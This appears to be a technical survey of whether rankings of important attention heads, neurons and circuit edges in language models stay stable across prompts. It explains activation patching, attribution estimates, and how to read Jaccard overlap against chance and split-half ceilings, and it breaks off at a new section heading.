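# Stability of Important Units in Language Models Across Prompts, Domains, Context Lengths and Sampling Temperature

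## What does it mean for a map of important units to be input-invariant?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations of its internal parts. Researchers studying language models often choose a behaviour, score each part of the model by how much it contributes, and publish the highest-scoring parts as a map of where the model produces the behaviour. The scores come from particular inputs, typically hundreds or thousands of prompts built from sentence templates. Anyone who uses the map for other inputs, for instance to edit or monitor the model, has to assume that those inputs would have given nearly the same map. A map is input-invariant if it stays unchanged, within measurement noise, over a stated range of inputs. This definition is ambiguous because "the map" can mean the list of parts, their scores, or the functions they perform.

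### The units

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. An attention head carries information between token positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and copies in a transformed, weighted mix of their vectors. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, and its individual entries are called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for 144 heads in all.

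Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs the model's activations through a wide layer in which only a few entries are active at once. They then score these entries, called features, instead of neurons. A transcoder is similar, but it approximates an MLP's output from its input, so a connection between two features can be split into a fixed weight and an input-dependent activation.

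The input to any component is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so we can also score a single connection, or edge, from one component to another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. "Unit" covers heads, neurons, features and edges. The choice of unit affects whether a map is invariant, because a head can have the same total effect on two prompts through different incoming edges. In that case, the map of heads stays the same while the map of edges changes.

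### One prompt as an example

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it to 26 attention heads. According to the paper, "duplicate token" heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name is repeated. "S-inhibition" heads at the end of the prompt pass this information to a few "name mover" heads, which as a result attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

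Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the John and Mary prompt above as its example, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The gap probably comes from the scoring rule, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some third word first. Importance scores also depend on how the model's output is scored.

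### How a score comes about

A score needs an output measure first. The usual one for IOI is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number that the model gives to each possible next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is

$$m(x) = z(\text{Mary} \mid x) - z(\text{John} \mid x).$$

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to each prompt and counts a value below zero as a wrong answer. Two common alternatives are the probability of "Mary" and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention, so it also reflects changes unrelated to the two names.

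The choice of measure can create or hide variation between inputs. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and one other name on every prompt, and that no other tokens compete. The head raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88% if the difference would otherwise be 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it would otherwise be 4. A map built on probability would therefore show the head as important on the first prompt and negligible on the second, even though its effect on the logit difference is the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference for this sort of reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, though they warn that a patch that merely damages the model can also change it by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

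The second step is to interfere with the unit. Ablation does this by removing the unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to 0, which Wang and colleagues found noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a certain average value. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the unit's output with its average over a reference set. Their reference prompts kept the grammar of the originals but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name appears at a given position and removed the information that one name appears twice.

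Activation patching takes the replacement value from one specific other input. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information of interest. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which the model has little reason to prefer either of the first two.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the one unit with its value from the corrupted run, and let everything downstream recompute.

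The score is the change in the output measure between the clean run and the patched run. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, whose subject is the variance of such scores, it is

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

Here $e$ is the unit, $x$ the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one, $M_e(\cdot)$ the unit's value on a given prompt, and $Y$ the output measure. The original puts an expectation around each term, but this makes no difference here because a forward pass with fixed weights returns one number. A helpful unit has a negative $S$ because patching it lowers the logit difference. Most people refer to the size of this drop, which is what "effect" means below.

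$S$ also depends on its third argument, the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues patched the heads that detect the repeated name in two ways. When the replacement came from prompts with altered information about where the first "John" stands, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement came from prompts with a different repeated name at the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. So the same heads can look essential or nearly irrelevant, depending on the corruption. Maps that use different corrupted prompts measure different effects, so a mismatch between them is not evidence that importance varies with the clean input.

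A patch can also run the other way, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first direction (noising) as a test of whether the unit is necessary to keep the behaviour, and the second (denoising) as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, because noising only one of them has no effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, for example, the logit difference fell by only 5% because "backup" heads took over. A low noising score therefore shows that the model can keep the behaviour without the unit when its other units are intact, but not that the unit does nothing.

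### Gradient approximations

Exact patching is slow. One patched run for each of GPT-2 small's edges on each of 1,000 prompts comes to more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

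$$\hat S = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v Y(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt and $\nabla_v Y(x)$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges on one prompt pair.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the patch. Syed and colleagues compared it with true patching effects on a small model that completes Python docstrings and found a weak match, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The estimate fails completely with KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum on the unpatched clean run and every gradient there is zero. Hanna and colleagues use integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which average the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and the clean prompt's embeddings. Five points are enough in practice.

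Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the remaining error of plain attribution patching as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $\delta$ is the change in the unit's activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. They find that this term reflects the network downstream of the unit. The downstream network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Because downstream activations differ from prompt to prompt, the error can differ too, and a unit whose true effect is constant may still get different estimates on different prompts.

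### Scores that do not come from an intervention

It takes less compute to skip interventions and call a unit important when it is strongly active, or when a head puts much attention weight on the relevant word. But these measures can mislead. In IOI, the name movers attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also found "negative name movers", which attend to names in the same way but push the output against the name they attend to. A ranking by attention weight would put both groups at the top, although one raises the logit difference and the other lowers it. For the name movers, attention weight correlates above 0.81 with how strongly they write the name, but researchers first had to establish that for these particular heads by other means.

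Ranking units by activation size has a related problem. A feature that responds to English text will be equally active on the John and Mary prompt and its corrupted version. Patching it changes nothing, so its causal score for this contrast is zero, yet a ranking by activation might place it first. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) makes a general point about probes, which are small models trained to read some property out of the activations. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. A ranking by activation can likewise be stable across inputs for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study.

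### From scores to a map

The scores of all units on one prompt make up a prompt-level map. Published maps are mostly averaged maps. The quantity behind them is the expected score over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of clean and corrupted pairs,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x_{\text{corr}}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right],$$

which researchers estimate by the mean over whatever prompts they have. An exact patch on a fixed pair is deterministic, so differences between exact scores on different prompts are real differences in effect. Noise enters through the gradient approximation and through the finite sample behind the mean. There is also a small choice about signs. Syed and colleagues average absolute scores. A unit that helps by 1 on half the prompts and hurts by 1 on the other half then gets an average of 1, while the formula above gives it 0.

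The next step is to select units by their scores. A threshold keeps every unit scoring above $\tau$, while top-k selection keeps the k highest, usually by absolute value so that units with a strong negative effect stay in. Hanna and colleagues instead build the set greedily, because this gave them more faithful circuits. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of components and edges that reproduces the behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it does so when ablation or patching has disabled everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues normalise faithfulness as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts respectively. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference.

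Averaging and selection both discard what a question about invariance needs. Consider two heads and two equally common types of prompt:

| | Effect on type 1 | Effect on type 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These heads look the same in an averaged map, but only head A is invariant. Head B is plausible. The two types might be prompts in which the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John ... John") and prompts in which it comes second. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2's circuits for single IOI prompts depend heavily on this order. The relevant split may differ between models. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped IOI prompts for the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,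 both name orders shared a cluster, while passive sentences and prompts with three people separated.

The selection rule also affects which units appear in the map. With a threshold of 0.3, the prompt-level map is {A, B} on type 1 and {A} on type 2, which describes the situation well enough. With a threshold of 0.7, it is {B} on type 1 and empty on type 2, so the invariant head, A, never appears. Top-1 selection gives {B} on type 1 and {A} on type 2. Head A's effect is the same on both types, but a unit can leave a top-k set when another unit's effect changes. In the averaged map the two heads tie, so which one ranks first depends on the sample. For example, a sample of 100 prompts with 53 of type 1 puts B ahead, 0.53 to 0.50.

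Faithfulness does not reveal the problem if it is also averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the corrupted baseline is 0, and a circuit lacks only head B. On average the circuit keeps 3.0 out of 3.5, or 86%, which would pass the 85% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, but on type 1 prompts it keeps only 71%.

### Three things "invariant" can mean

In the weakest sense, a map is input-invariant if the same units are selected on different inputs. The usual check is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two maps share divided by the number that appear in either. The result depends on the cut-off for counting a unit as important as well as on the model, and it can change even when the inputs do not. Nam and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to every head of several Llama 3 models, ten times on the same data with different random seeds, to see which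 heads support a task. On syntax and commonsense questions, more than half of the heads counted as supporting in at least one run, but in most of the models fewer than 5% did so in all ten. Several different sets of heads were each enough for the task, and the seed determined which set the procedure found.

A stricter reading is that the effects have the same size. A unit satisfies it over a range $R$ of prompt pairs, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

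$$\left| S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) - \mu_e \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (x, x_{\text{corr}}) \in R,$$

where $\mu_e$ is now the average over that range. This needs prompt-level scores. Neither of the first two readings implies the other. A head whose effect is 0.6 on one prompt and 3.0 on the next clears a threshold of 0.5 both times, and head A fails top-1 selection on half the prompts with an effect that is exactly constant.

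Input invariance can also mean that the units do the same job on every input, which readers often take a map to show. Importance scores can't show this, because they measure how much the output changes and not what information the unit carried. Franco and colleagues trace, for one prompt at a time, the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. They find that heads receive systematically different signals across formats of the IOI prompt, corresponding to different ways of picking out the right name. In a multilingual version, the components recur across languages, but the signals are often specific to one language. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar difference in induction heads, which earlier work had described as copying whatever followed a previous occurrence of the current token. In IOI, these heads' output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

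Maps can also overlap little when the model is doing the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for a single copying task from prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones. The selected edges differed, but edges found on one kind of prompt worked broadly on the others, and the paper found no reliable evidence that the model computed anything different. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether the computation has changed.

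### Invariant over what?

Each of these claims needs a stated range of inputs, because every map is invariant over a single prompt and probably very few are invariant over all possible text. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results hold for the prompt distribution that produced them and imply nothing about behaviour outside it. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew their prompts from 15 templates in which only the subject's name occurs twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names were repeated, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which the original templates could not have shown. A useful claim of invariance therefore specifies the templates, topics, prompt lengths and kind of corruption that it covers.

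An input-invariant map stays the same when the input changes and the weights don't. This is separate from whether important units are stable across separately trained models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts fixed and compared up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures, trained from different random starting points. A head in one copy has no designated counterpart in another, so they matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer. Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 0.70 in layer 5, against 1.0 in layer 1. These scores measure similarity in attention, not in causal effect. Even if the important heads differed between copies, each copy could still have a perfectly input-invariant map.

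## How is the overlap between two maps measured, and what counts as high?

Most comparisons of maps test the weakest kind of invariance, whether the same units are listed as important on different inputs, and report one overlap score. This score cannot be interpreted alone, because 0.45 can be about as high as the data allow in one comparison, while 0.78 can be barely above chance in another. A reader also needs the overlap of random sets and the overlap of two maps made from the same kind of prompts.

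### The Jaccard index

Written as a formula, the Jaccard index of two sets of units $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 0 when the sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Take a model with 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32) and two maps that each list the top 50. If the maps share 40 heads, their union has 50 + 50 − 40 = 60 heads and the index is 40/60, or 0.67. If they share 25, it is 25/75, or 0.33. For two sets of size $k$ with $s$ units in common,

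$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}, \qquad s = \frac{2kJ}{1+J}.$$

The index is therefore lower than the fraction of the list that the maps share. Two maps that share half of their heads score 0.33, and two that share two-thirds score 0.5.

### Chance overlap

Suppose that the second map is a random set of $k$ heads out of $N$. Each head in the first map then has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the expected number of shared heads is $k \times k/N = k^2/N$. In the example this is 2,500/1,024, or 2.4 heads. Putting it into the formula for $J$ gives

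$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k} = \frac{50}{1998} \approx 0.025,$$

which Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write as $k/(200-k)$ for sets that each hold $k$ percent of the heads. The result is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, but here the error is only about 0.0002.

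An overlap can be far above chance and still be low. The number of heads shared by two random top-50 sets has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so two maps with 10 heads in common are five standard deviations above chance. But their index is 0.11, and 40 of the 50 heads in each map are missing from the other.

This calculation also assumes that every head had the same chance of selection, but important heads often cluster in a few layers. If both maps lie entirely within the same eight layers, the pool has 256 heads, the expected number of shared heads is 2,500/256, or 9.8, and chance overlap rises to 50/462, or 0.11. Sharing 10 heads, a five-sigma result under the earlier assumption, is then about what chance predicts. A stricter null keeps the number of selected heads in each layer and chooses the heads at random within it. If the maps select $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ of the $n_\ell$ heads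 in layer $\ell$, the expected number of shared heads is $\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell / n_\ell$. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests the overlap between two tasks' heads against both kinds of null. If the overlap is above chance under the first null but not the second, the two maps select heads from similar layers, but there is no evidence that they select the same heads within those layers more often than chance.

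Overlap can also fall below chance. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, selected the top 10% of neurons for each of five personality traits and divided each pair's Jaccard index by its expected value under random selection. The ratio was far below 1 for every pair. The scoring rule probably explains much of this. A neuron scored highly for a trait if it responded more to that trait's questionnaire items than to the other four traits' items, so one neuron could hardly rank near the top for two traits.

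### What moves the index when the model stays the same

The choice of $k$ matters most when only a few units stand out. Suppose that the same 20 heads are clearly the most important in both maps, that noise decides their order, and that the other 1,004 heads are all noise:

| k | Expected number shared | Jaccard index | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
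| 50 | 20.9 | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 26.4 | 0.15 | 0.051 |

The model is the same in every row. A cut-off of 10 separates units with nearly equal scores, and a cut-off of 50 includes 30 units ranked only by noise. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports a decline in overlap for retrieval heads as $k$ goes from 20 to 50 to 100, which may therefore come from the tail of the ranking. Reporting the index at several values of $k$ helps.

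Tied scores can inflate the measured overlap between two maps. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs, one with all its weights and one with 75% of them fixed at zero. They ranked heads by how many connections each had in the extracted circuit, which left many heads tied. When ties were broken by the order in which the program lists the heads, the two top-10 sets overlapped at 0.666, because the same early-listed heads were put into both sets. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to about 0.028. The same thing can happen when comparing maps from two prompts.

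The Jaccard index of two maps can't exceed the size of the smaller map divided by the size of the larger. If all 20 units in one map are among the 60 in another, the index is 20/60, or 0.33, even though the maps don't conflict. This limit matters whenever a score threshold or a faithfulness target decides how many units a map keeps, because the maps can then differ in size.

Overlap also depends on the size of the units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits of any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models overlap at 0.62 to 1.00 when the units are whole components scored with EAP-IG. Neuron-level circuits overlap at no more than 0.19 in any model, except between two tasks that both use ARC questions. Chance doesn't explain this gap, because two random sets of 10% of the units score about 0.05 whether the 10% is 15 heads or 10,000 neurons. A plausible reason is that two tasks can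 use the same MLP but different neurons in it.

A high Jaccard index may mean little when the pool of units is very small. Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits twice from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The index was 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random sets of the same sizes scored 0.75 to 0.77. The chance formula gives such values when ten groups are drawn from a pool of only 11 or 12. The order of the groups agreed more than chance would predict, so the extraction was repeatable in a way that barely showed in the index.

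### More than two maps

Studies of several domains sometimes count the units that are important in all of them. The overlap across all domains is lower than the average pairwise overlap, usually much lower, because each additional map can only remove units from the intersection and add units to the union.

Any two domains can agree substantially even when no head is important in every domain. Suppose 60 heads matter overall, and each of five domains has a top-50 map that leaves out a different ten of them. Any two maps share 40 heads, so every pairwise index is 0.67. All five share only ten heads, so the index for the whole group is 10/60, or 0.17. Adding a sixth domain that leaves out those last ten would lower the group index to zero, with every pairwise index still at 0.67.

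The overlap expected by chance also changes when five maps are compared instead of two. Five random top-50 sets share $N(k/N)^5$ heads on average, or about 0.0003. Even one head that appears in all five maps is therefore far more than chance would give, although one shared head out of 50 would be unremarkable between two maps.

### Other measures of agreement

The alternatives to the Jaccard index each use different information, and each can give a misleading answer. In these invented pairs of maps, the Jaccard index and another measure disagree:

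| Pair of maps | Jaccard index | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units, all among the other map's 60 | 0.33 | Containment 1.00 |
| Same top 50 in the same order, other 974 heads in random order | 1.00 | Spearman 0.14, Kendall 0.10 |
| 40 of 50 shared, but each map's top ten absent from the other | 0.67 | Rank-biased overlap 0.14 |
| Same top ten in the same order, nothing else shared | 0.11 | Rank-biased overlap 0.85 |
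| One shared head with score 10, 49 unshared heads with score 1 in each map | 0.01 | Cosine similarity 0.67 |

**Containment** is the share of one set that lies in the other, $|A \cap B|/|A|$, so it depends on which set comes first. The overlap coefficient, which some papers also call containment, always divides by the size of the smaller set, so the order doesn't matter. Either measure can show that one set is nested inside the other. Nesting lowers the Jaccard index, as *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025), a study of topic models, points out. However, a large enough set will contain most of almost any other set. For example, a circuit that keeps half of all edges will contain about half of the edges in a random circuit.

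**Spearman's correlation** compares the ranks of all units in the two maps. **Kendall's correlation** is the share of unit pairs that the maps put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both avoid the cut-off, but they weight the order of unimportant units as heavily as the order of important ones. In the table, 95% of the heads are noise, so the correlations are close to zero although the maps have an identical top 50. The correlations can also be high when the leading heads change, if the unimportant heads keep a stable order. Kendall's correlation also requires both lists to have the same items, as *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (2023) notes, so it suits complete maps better than top-$k$ lists.

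**Rank-biased overlap** gives most weight to the top of the list. If $A_d$ is the share of units that the two lists have in common down to rank $d$, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top ranks, as *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) explains. The table uses 0.9 and stops at rank 50, which lowers the score. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares lists of sources from AI search engines, gives the maximum score for identical lists of length $k$ as $1-p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 0.995 for 50 units but only 0.65 for ten, so a score of 0.6 on two top-10 lists would be nearly perfect agreement. *Repeatability is not recovery* avoids this problem by using a version of the measure that extrapolates beyond the end of the lists.

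**Cosine similarity** treats the scores as two vectors and measures the angle between them. A few large scores dominate it, and values near 1 are common even when maps differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how attribution is spread over token positions for edges that two circuits share. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, the mean cosine was 0.995 for circuits from prompts with similarly common tokens and 0.989 for circuits from prompts that differed in how common the tokens were. The difference was statistically significant in a permutation test (p = 0.0001), although both means were close to 1. On the same profiles, total variation, a measure of the distance between distributions, was 0.034 for the first group and 0.054 for the second.

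All of these measures stay the same if every effect in one map doubles, so they can't test the stricter kind of invariance, in which effects keep their size. Ranking by absolute value also hides changes of sign, since a head whose effect goes from +2 to −2 keeps its place in the top-$k$ list.

### A stability table from Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports containment, the Jaccard index and a chance comparison side by side. The method changes a model slightly so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges, cuts the weakest, and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through what is left. Senthil Kumar ran it on eight models with three random seeds each, then compared the circuits from different seeds. These are the medians:

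| Task | Containment | Edge Jaccard index | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Repeated-token induction | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Python docstring completion | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

Containment here is the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger one. For IOI, containment is 0.93 but the Jaccard index is only 0.53, because the circuits from different seeds mostly share the same important edges but differ in size. A pair with exactly those two values would have one circuit about 1.7 times as large as the other. Some pairs are much more unequal. On Llama-3.2-3B, the three seeds gave IOI circuits of 8 to 267 edges, with a median of 10. Even if the smallest lay completely inside the largest, their Jaccard index would be 8/267, or 0.03.

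The multiples of chance in the last column depend on circuit size as well as overlap, which makes them hard to compare. Docstring completion has a higher Jaccard index than IOI but a much lower multiple of chance, because its circuits are larger and random sets of that size overlap more. The highest possible multiple also varies between models. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 treats each layer's attention as a single receiver, so it has 2,041 edges rather than the 32,491 in Hanna and colleagues' graph. The median IOI circuit there has 58 edges, so chance overlap is 0.014 and even identical circuits would reach only 69 times chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, with 10 edges out of 20,329, identical circuits would reach about 4,000 times chance. A multiple of 205 therefore rules out coincidence, but it can't show that IOI circuits are more stable than docstring circuits. The ratios in *LLMs Know They're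 Wrong and Agree Anyway* have the same problem, since they grow with the square root of the number of heads, and the paper also reports the plain fraction of shared heads.

The three seeds used the same data, so the table shows how consistent the procedure's results are across seeds. It doesn't directly measure the effect of changing the input. Anyone comparing condensed IOI circuits from two kinds of prompts would have to judge the result against 0.53 rather than 1.

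### The split-half ceiling

Researchers estimate how much noise the sample of prompts adds to an averaged map by randomly splitting the prompts from one condition into two halves, computing a map from each, and measuring the overlap. The average over many random splits is the split-half ceiling, an estimate of the highest overlap that any comparison with a different condition could reach. For example, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses split-half overlap within a task as the reference for overlap between tasks.

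Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, report these overlaps for a model that takes images as well as text. They ranked its heads by how much attention weight each puts on the relevant part of a picture and kept the top 100. Two random halves of the same pictures shared 96 to 99 heads, which sets the ceiling. Comics and photographs shared a median of 84, or 0.86 of the ceiling. Reading the attention from different token positions left 49 in common, or 0.50 of the ceiling. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from changing the pictures or the scoring method, and very little from noise. The scale needs to be stated with any fraction of the ceiling, because the fraction depends on it. The fractions above use counts of shared heads. On the Jaccard scale, 84 shared heads become 0.72 and the ceiling about 0.95, so the fraction drops from 0.86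 to 0.76.

Each half has only half the data, so it is noisier than the full sample and the ceiling is too low. The standard fix for correlations is the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a split-half correlation $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies it to a different measurement, how much irrelevant context changes a model's accuracy on each test question. In that case, an average split-half correlation of 0.73 would become 0.84. The formula doesn't work for the Jaccard index. The simple solution is to compute every map in the comparison from as many prompts as one half contains, as Kadir and Sonntag did with 200 strips of pictures.

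The two conditions may also differ in how noisy they are, in which case the ceiling on their correlation is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, which can't correlate above 0.85 even if they measure the same thing. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects for noise, but if the ceiling is low, the division also magnifies any noise left in the observed correlation.

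A corrected value above 1 means that some assumption has failed. In studies of prompts, one likely cause is pairing, where the second condition rewords the first condition's prompts. Both maps then reflect the peculiarities of the same names and facts, so they can agree more than two maps from separate halves do. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured this kind of inflation when comparing the internal geometry of two language models, and found that using the same sentences for both raised their agreement by 0.035. A study can avoid this inflation by drawing the two conditions from separate prompts.

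Some ceilings are too low to support any conclusion about change. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) correlates the heads' effects between two halves of a corpus and treats the effects as unresolvable when this correlation is below 0.3. If such effects correlate weakly with another measure, that is not evidence that the two are unrelated. Likewise, if two halves of the same data barely agree, low overlap between two domains does not show that the domains use different heads.

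Errors that affect both halves equally, such as a biased gradient estimate or a fixed order for breaking ties, raise the ceiling without making the map more accurate. With enough prompts, the averages of the two halves will also agree even if individual prompts rely on quite different heads.

### Reading an overlap of 0.45

Suppose that a study compares the top 60 of 1,024 heads on medical prompts with the top 60 on legal prompts and finds a Jaccard index of 0.45. Chance overlap is 60/1,988, or 0.03. Within each topic, two maps from separate samples of the same size overlap at 0.50. The observed value lies

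$$\frac{0.45 - 0.03}{0.50 - 0.03} \approx 0.89$$

of the way from chance to the ceiling.

The medical and legal maps share about 37 of their 60 heads. Chance would give three or four, and two samples on the same topic share 40. New prompts on the same topic therefore replace 20 heads and a change of topic replaces 23, so the topic itself accounts for only about three replacements. As far as samples of this size can show, the map is almost completely stable across the two topics. If the ceiling were 0.95, two samples on one topic would share 58 or 59 heads, and the same overlap of 0.45 would mean that the change of topic accounted for more than 20 replacements.

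Even the three heads may be due to sampling noise. If the ceiling varies between 0.45 and 0.55 across random splits, the results are not evidence that the topics differ. More prompts would raise the ceiling and could make a difference detectable.

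## How much does a map change when only the sample of prompts changes?

Two averaged maps of the same behaviour in the same model usually differ if they come from different prompts, even when the prompts were made from the same templates. This difference is the noise floor for every comparison between wordings, topics or prompt lengths, and changing one of these conditions may add very little to it. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the Jaccard overlap between circuits was at most 0.032 higher when they came from prompts with tokens of similar frequency than when the token frequencies differed.

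The noise floor has four sources. A unit's true effect differs from prompt to prompt, and gradient methods estimate it with some error. The average over a finite sample also differs from the average over all possible prompts. Finally, small changes in the scores can change which units the selection step picks.

### Exact effects on single prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the true effects of edges in GPT-2 small vary by patching every edge exactly, one prompt at a time. They did this on IOI and on Greater-Than, in which the model completes a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and any ending above 45 is correct. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of its effect across prompts by the size of its mean effect. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5. At that ratio, an edge with a mean effect of 1.0 has a standard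 deviation of 0.5, so effects of 0.5 and 1.5 are both ordinary. Because the patching was exact, this variation is a real difference between prompts of the same kind. If invariance means that a unit's effect keeps its size, such an edge counts as invariant only with a very wide tolerance.

When EAP, the simplest gradient method, estimated the same effects, the coefficient often exceeded 1. Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to noise that the approximation adds to the natural variation. But EAP scores generally varied less than the exact effects in absolute terms, and their coefficient was higher only because their means had shrunk even more. Either way, the averages of two edges lie closer together relative to the spread around them, so ranking the edges correctly takes more prompts.

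### How noisy scores become different sets

The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. Suppose that two edges lie on either side of the cut-off, with true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and that their effects vary independently. The normal distribution gives the probability that a sample puts them in the wrong order:

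| Prompts in the sample | Coefficient of variation 0.5 | Coefficient of variation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 45% |
| 100 | 23% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Edges with clearly different effects are much easier to separate. At a coefficient of variation of 0.5, an edge with half the average effect of another overtakes it in only about 0.2% of samples of ten prompts. Changing the sample therefore mostly changes which borderline edges enter the map. The Jaccard index doesn't account for this, because replacing an edge whose effect is 1.00 with one whose effect is 0.95 lowers the index as much as replacing it with one that has no effect.

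The table also relies on errors in the gradient estimates averaging out across prompts. An error with the same sign on most prompts doesn't average out, and it can put two edges in the wrong order no matter how many prompts are sampled.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

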